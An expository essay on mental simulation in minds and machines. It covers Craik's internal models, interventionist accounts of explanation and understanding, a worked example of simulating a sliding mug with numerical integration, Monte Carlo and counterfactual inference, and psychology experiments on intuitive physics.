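# Mental simulation in machines: answering what-if questions with internal models of physical situations

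## What is mental simulation, and what has it to do with understanding?

Mental simulation means running an internal model of a situation forward in steps to see what would happen. Psychologists use the idea to explain how people predict physical events, and AI researchers use it to build machines that can test an action in the model before taking it. Whether such a machine also understands the situation it models is disputed.

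Mental simulation means predicting what will happen by working forward from the present situation step by step. For example, when someone pushes a mug towards the edge of a table and lets go, a person or machine could start from the mug's current state, work out where it will be a moment later, then a moment after that, and continue until the mug stops or falls. They could also predict the outcome without simulation, by remembering what other mugs did or by applying a rule of thumb, such as that things pushed hard towards an edge fall off.

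The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its classic form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world around it and of its own possible actions. It can then try out alternatives on the model, choose the best and react to dangers before they arrive. Craik's favourite example was bridge design. An engineer can design a bridge in thought and be confident that it will bear a train, which is much cheaper than building and testing a series of real bridges.

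Craik divided prediction into three stages. The thinker translates outside events into symbols, reasons from these to other symbols, and translates those back into events. With the mug, the push and the distance to the edge become numbers or patterns of nerve activity, a process in the head turns these into later patterns, and the person reads the result as "it will fall" and puts out a hand. Machines can do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a device of pulleys and levers, added oscillations of different frequencies so that the height of the sum followed the height of the tide at each moment. It looked nothing like the sea, but Craik required only that a model work in the same way as the process it stands for, in the respects that matter at the time. A mental model of a mug therefore need not be a picture of one. Craik also expected every model to break down somewhere, because it will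 have some properties that the original lacks.

### Steps that stand for states

Craik's hypothesis was broader than what psychologists and engineers now call mental simulation. He held that thought is essentially symbolism, and he counted words and numbers among the symbols.

A *state* is the model's description of the situation at one moment. For the mug, this includes its position and speed, and perhaps also its weight and the roughness of the table. A *transition rule* computes the next state from the current one and the agent's action, if there is one. In symbols, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), where s is the state, a the action and f the rule. The agent applies the rule to the starting state, then to each result in turn. One such imagined run is a *rollout*, and the agent gets its answer by checking whether the mug ever passes the edge in the rollout.

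Many computations proceed in steps without being simulations. Suppose a program stores a picture of the mug, with a word printed on its side, as a grid of numbers. To turn the picture through a right angle, the program can swap the grid's rows with its columns and then reverse each row. After the first step, the grid shows a mirror-image mug with the word running backwards, which nobody can produce by turning a real mug. A simulation of the same turn would show the mug at ten degrees, then at twenty, and so on, and a real mug could be in every one of those positions. *Computer Simulations in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a computer simulation in the narrowest sense as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. Mental simulation also requires the steps to correspond to moments in the process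 being modelled.

Because each step stands for a state, an agent can stop a rollout halfway and find out things it did not set out to learn, such as whether the mug will knock over a glass on its way to the edge. The grid trick's only useful output is the final picture.

Simulation also differs from argument, even where the two lead to the same answer. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, discuss two glasses of equal height, one wide and one thin, filled to the same level. If both are tipped at the same rate, the wide glass spills first. People often get this wrong, but many get it right when they close their eyes, imagine holding the glasses and tilt their hands until the water seems about to spill. One can also argue for the answer. If the wide glass is as wide as it is tall, and half full, its water reaches the lip at 45 degrees, because the diagonal cuts the glass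 into two equal halves. The thin glass has a steeper diagonal and must tip further. This argument explains why the answer is right, while a person who only imagines the tilt can't say much about why.

### Prediction, intervention, counterfactual

An agent can use a model to answer several kinds of question, and success with one kind does not guarantee success with another. In a *prediction question*, the agent must say what will happen next if nobody interferes, for example when a mug is already sliding. It runs the model from the present state. In an *intervention question*, the agent must say what will happen if someone takes a particular action, such as laying a book across the mug's path. The agent must change the state, or feed in an action, before it runs the model.

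A *counterfactual question* asks how a particular past event would have gone if something had been different. For example, someone pushed a mug, and it fell off the table and broke. Would it have fallen if there had been a cloth on the table? General knowledge about cloths and mugs does not settle this, because the push may have been hard. The agent has to infer from what happened how hard this push was, hold that fixed, change only the table's surface, and run the model again.

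The difference between prediction and intervention matters most for what follows. The philosopher James Woodward (1997) illustrates it with a barometer in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but adjusting the dial can't stop the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, if a lamp hangs over the mug, the mug's shadow reaches the edge of the table just before the mug falls, so a system that has watched many mugs could predict falls very well from shadows alone. But if asked how to keep the mug from falling, it might suggest moving the lamp, which would move the shadow without preventing the fall.

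### From explaining to understanding

Woodward holds that being able to answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions is necessary and sufficient for explaining something. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Physicists derive its strength by treating the wire as a row of tiny charges and adding up their effects. In the resulting formula, the field grows with the density of charge and shrinks with distance, so one can work out what the field would be with twice the charge or further away. With the same method, one can also work out the field if someone bent the wire into a circle or replaced it with a sphere. The derivation also shows that some changes make no difference, such as using iron instead of copper.

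The answers have to concern interventions, as Woodward defines them. To test whether one thing affects another, one must change the first by a process that affects the second only through the first and is independent of the second's other causes. Someone who tilts the table to speed up the mug, hoping to learn whether its speed decides its fall, has not intervened on speed alone. The definition does not mention people, so a gust of wind can count as an intervention if it has the right causal history. Woodward's 1997 paper deals only with explanations of general patterns, though he says he believes the account can be extended to single events. Its argument is therefore least applicable to the counterfactual question about this one broken mug.

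Explanations can also be shallow or deep. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, measure an explanation's depth by the range of changes under which its generalisation still holds. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height of a drop to the time it takes. It holds for different heights near the ground but fails for drops from very far up, or on Mars. Newton's laws yield a formula that also holds in those cases, because it includes the planet's mass and radius as variables.

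Two Finnish philosophers connect explanation to understanding. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability, which people show by controlling a thing, anticipating what it will do, or explaining it to others. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, define it as the ability to make correct what-if inferences. The more of these inferences people can make, and the more precise the inferences are, the more they understand. A child who knows that a harder push sends the mug off the table has some understanding, but an engineer who can also say what a cloth, a wet patch or a heavier mug would change understands more.

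On this account a mental model is not itself understanding, though having one often makes understanding possible. Ylikoski points out that we judge whether people understand by what they can do, and that we would judge an inner model by the same performance. The feeling of understanding is even weaker evidence. Ylikoski reports experiments in which the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and then to explain in detail how they worked. The ratings dropped sharply after the attempt, and many participants were shocked at their own ignorance. Kuorikoski (2009) argues in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* that confusing the feeling with the ability has muddled the debate over whether computer simulations give scientists understanding. The same confusion can arise with imagined scenes, since a vivid picture of a mug toppling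 can be convincing and wrong.

### Right answers from the wrong source

Correct answers alone don't seem to be enough for understanding. A clerk could answer every what-if question about the mug correctly by consulting a vast lookup table, but hardly anyone would say that the clerk understands sliding mugs.

Part of the reply is that real lookup tables have gaps, and trying to answer what-if questions reveals them. Ten features of the situation (the push, the distance to the edge, the roughness of the table and so on) with ten settings each make ten billion rows, and most real cases would still fall between them. Hitchcock and Woodward consider a doctored version of Galileo's law that is correct at a handful of listed heights and wrong everywhere else. They deny that this version explains anything, comparing it to a stopped watch, which is exactly right twice a day. To rule out such cases,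 they require a generalisation to hold under every small change around the actual case.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that failed a test of this kind. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained it to give directions in Manhattan, and its directions between any two points were nearly perfect. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A system with a consistent street map could have found a way round, but this one had learned a patchwork of local rules of thumb. The mild intervention revealed this after ordinary prediction questions had failed to.

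The reply does not answer the case of a table with no gaps. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski judge understanding by performance, and although they say it is more than memorised truths, it is hard to see how they could deny it to a clerk whose answers are never wrong. I think they should accept this, and that doing so does little harm to their view. Filling in such a table would take either an impossible number of experiments or something else that could already work out the answers, and the understanding would plausibly lie in whatever worked them out.

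Another difficulty arises when users cannot follow how a simulator works. A climate model performs far more calculations than anyone could check by hand, and philosophers call such processes opaque. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why its results arise. A scientist may then get a correct answer without knowing how the simulator reached it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski reply that the one who understands is the "model-modeler pair", the scientist and the simulator together, just as a person with pencil and paper can do sums that the person alone cannot. They distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand the world, and allow that scientists can learn to understand much about the world through a model they understand imperfectly. Siegel accepts Woodward's view of explanation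 but denies that explaining something by providing a model amounts to understanding it.

The dispute seems less specific to computers given the tilting glasses, where people found the answer by imagining the situation but did not know the reason for it. Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that people can still learn from such simulations, and that repeating them reduces the opacity. The mug example suggests how repetition helps. A single rollout shows that the mug falls. Rerunning it with a gentler push, then a rougher table, then a different colour of mug shows whether the fall depends on each of these, which is the information Woodward asks of an explanation.

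### A weak claim and a strong one

A weak claim about simulation is that it is one useful tool for answering what-if questions, alongside rules, remembered cases and rough heuristics. This is true if running a model improves the answers in some worthwhile class of cases. A stronger claim is that simulation is the core of physical understanding. On this view, people and machines that cope with a wide range of changes to a physical situation do so because they run a model of it, and other methods succeed only in familiar situations. To support the stronger claim, one would have to show that good physical reasoners simulate, and that other methods cannot match them when the situation changes.

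The what-if account of understanding is compatible with both simulation and rules. Ylikoski expressly allows that the ability to answer what-if questions may have different foundations, as long as the answers are correct, so a machine that reasoned about mugs entirely by rules could understand them perfectly well. The strong claim therefore needs evidence about what produces the right answers. Craik proposed modelling as a hypothesis to test, and conceded that a mind may not function only in this way.

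## How does a machine run an imagined scenario?

A program runs an imagined scenario by applying its transition rule again and again, beginning from a complete description of the situation. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, set out the procedure as a loop. In slightly simplified form it looks like this:

```
simulate(state, dt):
    t = 0
    trajectory = [(t, state)]
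    repeat:
        state = update(state, dt)
        t = t + dt
        add (t, state) to trajectory
    until the stopping condition holds
    return trajectory
```

The *time step*, written dt, is the amount of imagined time each pass through the loop covers. The update is the transition rule, which programmers can write by hand or a network can learn from examples. The stopping condition ends the run once the answer is clear, for instance when the mug has come to rest or gone over the edge.

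### The mug, step by step

Suppose someone slides a mug across a table and lets go when its speed v is 1.5 metres per second and its centre is 0.40 metres from the edge. The friction coefficient μ, which measures how strongly the surfaces resist sliding, is 0.3. This case is simple enough to solve without a simulation. Friction slows the mug at a constant rate μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The mug therefore slides v²/(2μg), or 0.38 metres, and its centre stops 2 centimetres short of the edge.

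For the simulation, the state needs only two numbers, the distance x that the mug has travelled and its speed v. The simplest update rule is the *explicit Euler* method:

```
x = x + v * dt
v = max(0, v - mu * g * dt)
```

With a time step of 0.1 seconds, and with the edge ignored so that the run continues until the mug stops, the loop gives these values:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Simulated distance (m) | Exact distance (m) |
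|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.150 | 0.135 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.271 | 0.241 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.362 | 0.318 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.423 | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.456 | 0.382 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.459 | 0.382 |

The speeds are right because friction removes the same amount in every full step, but the distances are too long. The first line of the rule moves the mug as if it kept its old speed for the whole step, while a real mug slows down during the step. The simulated mug passes the edge before 0.4 seconds, so the program wrongly predicts a fall. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the mug stops at 0.39 metres and stays on the table, but the program needs 51 passes through the loop instead of 6.

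Most scenarios have no formula to check the result against, but a user can halve the time step and run the simulation again. For the mug, steps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 seconds give distances of 0.459, 0.420, 0.401 and 0.392 metres. The first three runs all predict a fall, so a user who checked only whether the mug falls would stop too early. The gap between successive distances roughly halves each time, which points to a final value of about 0.38 metres.

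### Errors that a short step can't always cure

Physics software usually updates the speed first and then moves the object at the new speed, a method called *semi-implicit Euler*. *Computation*, a chapter in the manual for MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, describes this method as strictly better than the explicit version. For the mug, it is hardly better. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the mug stops at 0.31 metres. The error is about as large as the explicit version's but in the other direction, though the verdict happens to be right.

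The semi-implicit rule's advantage shows in simulations of things that swing. Davis and Marcus describe a pendulum, simulated with a simple Euler rule, that swings higher each time and eventually goes round in a full circle, although nothing is pushing it. With the semi-implicit rule and reasonably short time steps, the errors in a simple pendulum's energy largely cancel over each swing instead of accumulating.

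Fast, thin objects cause a different problem. In another of Davis and Marcus's examples, someone holds one compact disc flat in the air and drops a second onto it from a metre above. The falling disc arrives at about 4.5 metres per second. If the time step is longer than a third of a millisecond, the disc can be above the other at one step and below it at the next, so the program misses the collision. Robot simulations often use longer steps. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report 2 to 4 milliseconds in the benchmarks they examined, during which the disc would fall 9 to 18 millimetres.

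Shorter steps reduce such errors but take more computing, and according to MuJoCo's manual, the right range depends on the model. *CENIC* (2025) calls the choice of step size a central limitation of simulators that advance in this way. It proposes a method that adjusts the step during the run to meet an accuracy target, so the program can take long steps while the mug slides freely and short ones when it hits something. Most earlier tools of this kind were too slow for robotics. *CENIC* reports running a difficult scene with thin objects and heavy robot arms at more than three times real-time speed.

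### What a physics engine adds

The loop above treats the mug as a point, and its programmer knew in advance that the mug would slide in a straight line without tipping, turning or hitting anything. A physics engine has to work without that knowledge. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical engine as having three main routines. One computes how bodies would move without contact, one finds where bodies touch, and one computes the contact forces.

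The engine often uses simplified shapes to find where bodies touch. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues explain in *Mind Games* that video game engines keep a detailed shape for drawing and a cruder one, such as a box, for detecting collisions. MuJoCo replaces an irregular shape with its *convex hull*, roughly the shape it would have if wrapped tightly in film. A mug modelled this way has no hollow, so a sugar cube dropped into it would stop at the rim. To avoid this, the user has to build the mug out of several convex pieces.

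Real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and microscopic bumps catching on one another. Computing all this would be far too slow, so engines reproduce only its two main effects. Surfaces do not pass through each other, and surfaces that slide over each other lose energy. In the idealised version, bodies that are apart exert no force on each other, and friction can't exceed the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. If the mug weighs 0.3 kilograms, the table pushes up on it with 2.9 newtons, so with a friction coefficient of 0.3, friction can reach 0.88 newtons. Friction on a sliding mug is the full 0.88 newtons. If someone nudges a resting mug with 0.5 newtons, friction is exactly 0.5 newtons and the mug stays where it is.

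In the short loop, the "max(0, …)" stood in for this behaviour. Without it, the sixth step would have left the mug sliding backwards at 0.27 metres per second. An engine solves for the contact forces, and the solution determines whether each pair of surfaces separates, sticks or slides, so the engine doesn't need a special line of code for each case.

Engines also handle *constraints*, which are limits on how bodies may move relative to each other. A hinge lets a door swing but not slide, and a stop keeps a drawer from coming out too far. In each step, MuJoCo works out where every body is, lists the contacts, computes the accelerations that gravity and motors would cause on their own, corrects them for contacts and constraints, and advances the simulation to the next moment. To save work, many engines skip bodies that have come to rest until something hits them.

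Physics engines can also fail in ways that a shorter time step would not obviously reveal. Zhou and colleagues watched a robot-control model correctly place a can in a basket in a simulation run on the PhysX engine. Then, in a single step, the engine wrongly computed that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall. It removed the overlap at once, which raised the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and the can flew out. The benchmark counted this as the robot's failure. Across five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the model's 44 failures included such an event. Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts to a fixed threshold in the engine's collision code. With a smaller threshold, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

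### Running the scene many times

A single rollout needs an exact value for everything in the state, but people rarely know values such as a table's friction exactly. The usual remedy is *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which the program draws the unknown values at random from a range or distribution, runs a rollout, and repeats this many times. The share of rollouts in which an event happens is an estimate of its probability.

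Suppose the friction coefficient is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. At 1.5 metres per second the mug falls whenever friction is below 0.287, so about 37% of rollouts end in a fall. A hundred rollouts usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of this, and ten thousand usually come within about one. More rollouts do not remove errors in the update rule, however. With explicit Euler and steps of 0.01 seconds, the estimate settles at about 42%, because each simulated mug slides a few millimetres too far.

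The program can now answer an intervention question, such as what would happen if the person pushed more gently. It sets the starting speed to 1.2 metres per second, keeps the same range of friction values, and runs the batch again. Even on the slipperiest table in the range the mug slides only 0.29 metres, so it never falls. At 1.6 metres per second it falls in 76% of rollouts, and at 1.7 in all of them.

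Setting the speed is different from selecting rollouts that happen to have that speed. In a model where people push harder on tables that look rough, the rollouts with gentle pushes would mostly involve slippery tables, making gentle pushing look more dangerous than it is. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, represents an action by deleting the part of the model that normally determines a variable and giving that variable a fixed value. In the mug model, this cuts the link from the table's roughness to the push and leaves friction unchanged.

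Selecting rollouts is the right method for a different sort of question, such as how often a mug that falls leaves the table at less than 0.3 metres per second. The program discards the runs in which the mug stays on the table and counts the slow falls among the rest, which gives about 31%. This method wastes most of its runs when the condition is rare. Davis and Marcus give the example of someone who sees a nut on a bolt and wants to know how many turns will remove it. A program that draws random shapes for nuts and bolts separately will practically never produce a pair that fits, so it has no runs to count. A batch of rollouts can also miss a rare but serious danger.

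Every Monte Carlo estimate also depends on the chosen distribution. If friction could be as low as 0.20, the same push would end in a fall 58% of the time instead of 37%. Davis and Marcus doubt that probabilities can always represent ignorance, and point out that there is no natural distribution over all possible shapes. Their objection matters less for the mug, because someone could measure friction on a few similar tables, than for an unfamiliar object half hidden from view.

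### What would have happened

Suppose someone pushed the mug at 1.5 metres per second and it stopped after 0.35 metres. Would it have fallen if the push had been 1.7 metres per second? Pearl, a computer scientist, answers counterfactual questions like this in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. *Infer the hidden cause.* Rearranging the stopping formula gives μ = v²/(2gd), where d is the distance the mug slid. With the observed values, friction was about 0.33.
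2. *Change the action.* The speed becomes 1.7 metres per second. Friction stays at 0.33, because a harder push would not have changed the table.
3. *Rerun.* The mug would have slid about 0.45 metres and gone over the edge.

The machine uses the observed stopping point of 0.35 metres only in the first step, and the rerun can end at a different point. Pearl illustrates the difference with the assassination of President Kennedy. If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, then someone else did, because Kennedy was killed. But few people believe that if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have. The second claim reruns history without assuming Kennedy's death, which the first claim takes as given.

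The first move made no difference to the answer at 1.7 metres per second, since the mug falls at every friction value in the range, but it matters at 1.55 metres per second. Someone who knew only that friction lay between 0.25 and 0.35 would put the chance of a fall at 56%, while someone who had also seen this mug stop at 0.35 metres would conclude that it would have slid 0.37 metres and stayed on.

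The three moves also work with uncertain measurements. If the observer knows the stopping point only to within a centimetre, the program can draw friction values from the original range, simulate the actual push with each, and keep only those that bring the mug to rest between 0.34 and 0.36 metres. It keeps about 19% of the values, which lie between 0.319 and 0.337. Rerunning the simulation with these values at 1.7 metres per second gives slides of 0.44 to 0.46 metres, so the mug always goes over the edge. At 1.6 metres per second, the mug falls with some values and stays on with others, so the measurement is not precise enough to determine whether it would fall.

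The method relies on knowing what would have stayed the same. *What is a counterfactual*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a game that involves a die. We can say how the game would have gone after a different move only if we know whether the same number would still have come up. The same problem would arise for the mug if a guest had spilled water on the table just before the push. If the oncoming push startled the guest, a gentler one might have left the table dry, and the friction inferred from the actual slide would no longer apply. Experiments cannot always resolve such doubts. As Pearl notes, nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated to see whether they would have recovered anyway.

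### Finding hidden properties by trial

For the mug, a formula turned the stopping distance into a friction value. A walking robot or a tumbling box usually has no such formula, so programs search for the values instead. They run the simulation with different values and keep those that best match what actually happened. Engineers call this *system identification*. With the mug, a friction value of 0.25 gives a slide of 0.459 metres, 0.32 gives 0.358, and 0.33 gives 0.348, which is closest to the observed 0.35.

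*A Survey on Machine Learning Approaches for Modelling Intuitive Physics* (2022) describes a 2015 system that worked out the mass, shape and friction of an object sliding down a ramp by trying values in a physics engine. *PhysMind* (2026) uses test scenes that require similar reasoning. An object slides across a ramp and a platform, and its friction can be estimated from how quickly it slows down. The system must predict whether the object will stop short of a coloured target, reach it or pass it. Agents can also fit a simulator to video, as in *Asking the World* (2026).

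*PaletteSim* (2026) tries up to 51,200 sets of values (80 rounds of 640) to fit the physical properties of a humanoid robot. Each new round samples values near the best ones from the previous round. *PaletteSim* fits the values to the first 1.6 seconds of recorded motion, then tests them on the next half second, which the search has not used.

Gradients can shorten the search. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators that compute how the outcome would change if a parameter changed slightly. For the mug, if the first guess for friction is 0.30, each extra 0.01 shortens the slide by about 1.3 centimetres. The simulated slide is 3.2 centimetres too long, so the next guess is about 0.325, and one more correction gives 0.328. Collisions make this harder, because a tiny change in a parameter can decide whether two objects touch. The survey also reviews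 evidence that trial and error sometimes works better.

A fitted value can be wrong even when the simulation matches the observation. If the program fits the mug's slide using explicit Euler with steps of 0.1 seconds, it needs a friction value of 0.42 to make the mug stop at 0.35 metres, because the extra friction compensates for the method's overshoot. The fitted model then predicts a slide of 0.43 metres for a push at 1.7 metres per second, close to the true 0.45, but for a push at 3 metres per second it predicts 1.23 metres instead of 1.40.

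Different combinations of values can also produce the same motion. The mug's slide doesn't reveal its mass, which cancels out of the formula, or whether the table is level. The mug stops at 0.35 metres on a level table with a friction coefficient of 0.33, and also on a table that rises by two degrees towards the edge with a coefficient of 0.29. The two models predict the same distance for every push towards the edge, at any speed. But if someone pushes the mug the other way at 1.5 metres per second, the first model predicts a slide of 0.35 metres and the second predicts 0.44.

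Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, address this by choosing which motions to record. In one of their examples, a force moves an object whose mass and damping (resistance that grows with speed) are both unknown. Fast, abrupt movement provides a lot of information, but a heavier object with less damping would move in nearly the same way. Alternating between phases dominated by acceleration and phases dominated by speed makes it possible to distinguish mass from damping. For robots with dozens of unknown properties, they automate the choice by searching for motions in which changes to the other properties can't reproduce the effect of any one property. In simulated tests, including ones with a four-legged robot and a humanoid, their method reduced errors in the estimated properties by an average of 39.6%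 compared with the best earlier method.

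## Do people reason about physical things by simulating them?

Those who argue that simulation can work as a general method, and not only in scenes a programmer has prepared, usually point to people. Someone who has never seen a particular stack of dishes can usually tell whether it is about to topple. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, attribute this to an "intuitive physics engine" in the mind, and write that they know of no plausible competitor for predicting what will happen in everyday scenes. If they are right, the mind is a working example for anyone who wants to build a machine with general physical competence, but if people mostly do something else, the claim that simulation can work as a general method loses its best evidence.

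### Turning shapes and tracing pulleys

Psychologists first measured something like mental simulation with shapes rather than physical events. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each and had them pull one lever for "same" and another for "different". Each drawing showed an arm made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs the two arms had the same shape, and in the other half one was a mirror image of the other. When two identical arms faced the same way, participants took about one second to answer. The time rose linearly with the angle between the arms, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person, or roughly 60 degrees per second.

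Response time would be expected to rise steadily if people turned one arm through all the positions in between until it matched the other. A program that rotates a shape by multiplying its coordinates takes no longer for 160 degrees than for 20. Participants also took no longer when the arm had turned in depth than when the drawing had turned on the page, although a turn in depth changes the length and angle of the drawn lines. They seem to have turned a solid object rather than a flat picture, and they said so when asked. Nothing pushes or falls in this task, so it is evidence that people transform imagined objects step by step, but not that they compute physics.

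Mary Hegarty's pulley studies come closer to physics. Participants looked at a diagram of three pulleys, a weight and one or two ropes, and judged which way a given pulley would turn if someone pulled the free end of the rope. Hegarty (2004) reports in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* that people took longer for the middle pulley than for the upper one, and longest for the lower one. If they had pictured the whole system moving at once, as it does in reality, they should have needed about the same time for each. Their eyes went to the pulley in question and to the parts between it and the pulled rope, but not to the parts beyond it. Hegarty concluded that people simulate a machine piece by piece, following the chain of causes. *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning* describes a related experiment in which people with low spatial ability made more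 errors when they had to imagine more parts moving, while people with high spatial ability were fairly accurate throughout.

This piecemeal reasoning need not be simulation, though. A person could think "this rope goes down, so that pulley turns clockwise, so the next rope goes up", and this would also take longer for later pulleys. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues make this point in *Probabilistic Models of Physical Reasoning*, a review by several leading proponents of the simulation account. Gears are a better test. Schwartz and Black asked people whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on its neighbour once both had turned, and the time they took grew with the angle of the turn, as it had with the arms. When the gears were drawn as a bare schematic diagram, people tended to compare distances along the two rims instead.

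The puzzle of the two tilting glasses, which people solve better by imagining the tilt, shows that people can imagine more than shapes. People who imagined molasses instead of water tilted the glass further before the imagined liquid poured, and explained that molasses responds more slowly. When they lay down and held the glass sideways, so that it had its usual position relative to their bodies but not to the ground, they could no longer do the task. Gravity evidently affects the imagined pouring whether or not people want it to.

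### A noisy physics engine

Battaglia and colleagues proposed a specific mechanism and compared its output with people's answers. Their model is a physics engine with two additions. It shifts every block in a tower at random, typically by about a fifth of the length of the block's shorter side, because people can't see exactly where each block is. It also gives the tower a random push, about as strong as a light tap, to represent a draught or a vibration. It then runs the engine and records what share of the blocks fall. The model's judgment is the average over many runs. This is the Monte Carlo method described for the mug, with uncertainty about positions instead of friction.

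In the main experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the noisy model, where 1 would be a perfect match. An engine that started from the exact positions had a correlation of only 0.64, even though it gave the right answer every time. People were right about 66% of the time. One tower stood, but was so delicately balanced that almost any small shift would have brought it down. People wrongly rated it one of the least stable, and it also collapsed in nearly all the noisy runs.

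The model's success across several tasks is stronger evidence than any single correlation. With the noise settings unchanged, its predictions of which way a tower would fall were within 45 degrees of people's judgments for 89% of towers. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, a version that included the weights matched people's ratings better (a correlation of 0.80) than one that left them out (0.63). In the last experiment, people judged whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would land on the floor if something bumped the table they were on. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.89, against 0.68 for a version that left out the obstacles fixed to the table. Combinations of picture features, such as the height of the tower, predicted people's answers less well than the model in every experiment, although Battaglia and colleagues had tailored the combinations to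 each one.

People probably run only a few simulations for each judgment, rather than hundreds. Battaglia and colleagues estimated about three to seven, based on how much a person's judgments varied when they saw the same tower again. Judgments based on fewer simulations should vary more.

Even so, people's answers can match a physics engine's without people having reached them in the same way. For example, a formula for a ball's parabolic path after release gives the same landing point as the engine. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, object that the newer studies rely almost entirely on people's answers, while the older work also measured time and eye movements. They also see a conflict with the pulley studies, because if people follow a machine one part at a time, it is unclear how they could simulate a collapsing tower, in which every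 block can affect every other at once. The tower studies are a narrow test, with upright rectangular blocks and uncertainty only about each block's position, not its shape or tilt.

### Traces of the steps in between

If people simulate, they should pass through intermediate states that might leave traces. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues looked for these traces in counterfactual judgments. They showed people clips in which ball A struck ball B, and asked whether A had caused B to go through a gate. By their account, people answer by imagining the scene without A and simulating where B would have gone. The more certain people are that B would have missed the gate without A, the more strongly they should agree that A was the cause. Smith and colleagues report that judgments followed this pattern closely. In a second study, eye tracking showed that people deciding about causes looked along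 the path B would have taken without A, which never appeared on the screen. People who only had to judge what had actually happened did not look along this path.

Response times also suggest that people simulate. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues asked people whether a ball would pass through a hole, and varied how close the call was. People took longest when the noisy simulator's runs split about evenly between yes and no, as expected if they keep running simulations until one answer is clearly ahead. The times suggested an average of two to four runs per decision.

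Brain imaging has identified regions that may simulate physical events. In a study by Fischer and colleagues (2016), areas near those involved in planning movements and using tools responded more strongly when people predicted physical events or just watched them. R. T. Pramod, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues later showed that activity in these areas differs between stable and unstable scenes, and other researchers could infer an object's weight from it. In 2025, Pramod, Kanwisher and colleagues tested whether these areas predict events. They found that the pattern of activity that appears when people see two objects touch also appears when they can foresee the contact but have not yet seen it.

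That result shows that these regions represent an expected future state, but not how the brain arrived at it. A scanner that registers changes over seconds can hardly follow an imagined ball along its path. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a separate capacity for physical reasoning, but leaves the mechanism open for a similar reason. It notes that rules could be about as flexible as a simulator if they described general physical behaviour rather than particular scenarios.

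### Errors that noise does not explain

If a noisy simulator starts from slightly wrong positions and applies correct physics, its answers should scatter around the truth. Many human errors, however, are consistently biased in one direction.

Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed people a drawing of a curved tube, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The ball goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. Many people drew a path that kept curving. Noise in judging the ball's speed or position would make some drawings bend left and others right, but it would not make them keep curving in the same direction as the tube.

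Balance beams are just as hard for the theory to explain. A beam tips towards the side where weight times distance from the middle is greater. A beam with two weights at the fourth peg on one side (2 × 4 = 8) and three at the second peg on the other (3 × 2 = 6) therefore tips towards the two weights, but someone who only counts the weights gets this wrong. Untrained people make such mistakes systematically. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* that imperfect perception can't explain these mistakes, and point out that a beam is a kind of tower. The random procedure that built the towers for the 2013 experiments would occasionally produce one. They add that the same engine reproduces the behaviour of gyroscopes, which people find hard to believe even when holding one.

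The cut pendulum has become the standard example because people's accuracy depends on the task they are given. Kevin Smith, Battaglia and Edward Vul asked participants what happens to a swinging weight when someone cuts its string. When participants drew the path, they did very badly, and many drawings had the wrong general shape. They were much more accurate, although the physics was the same, when they placed a bucket to catch the weight or a blade to cut the string so that the weight would land on a target.

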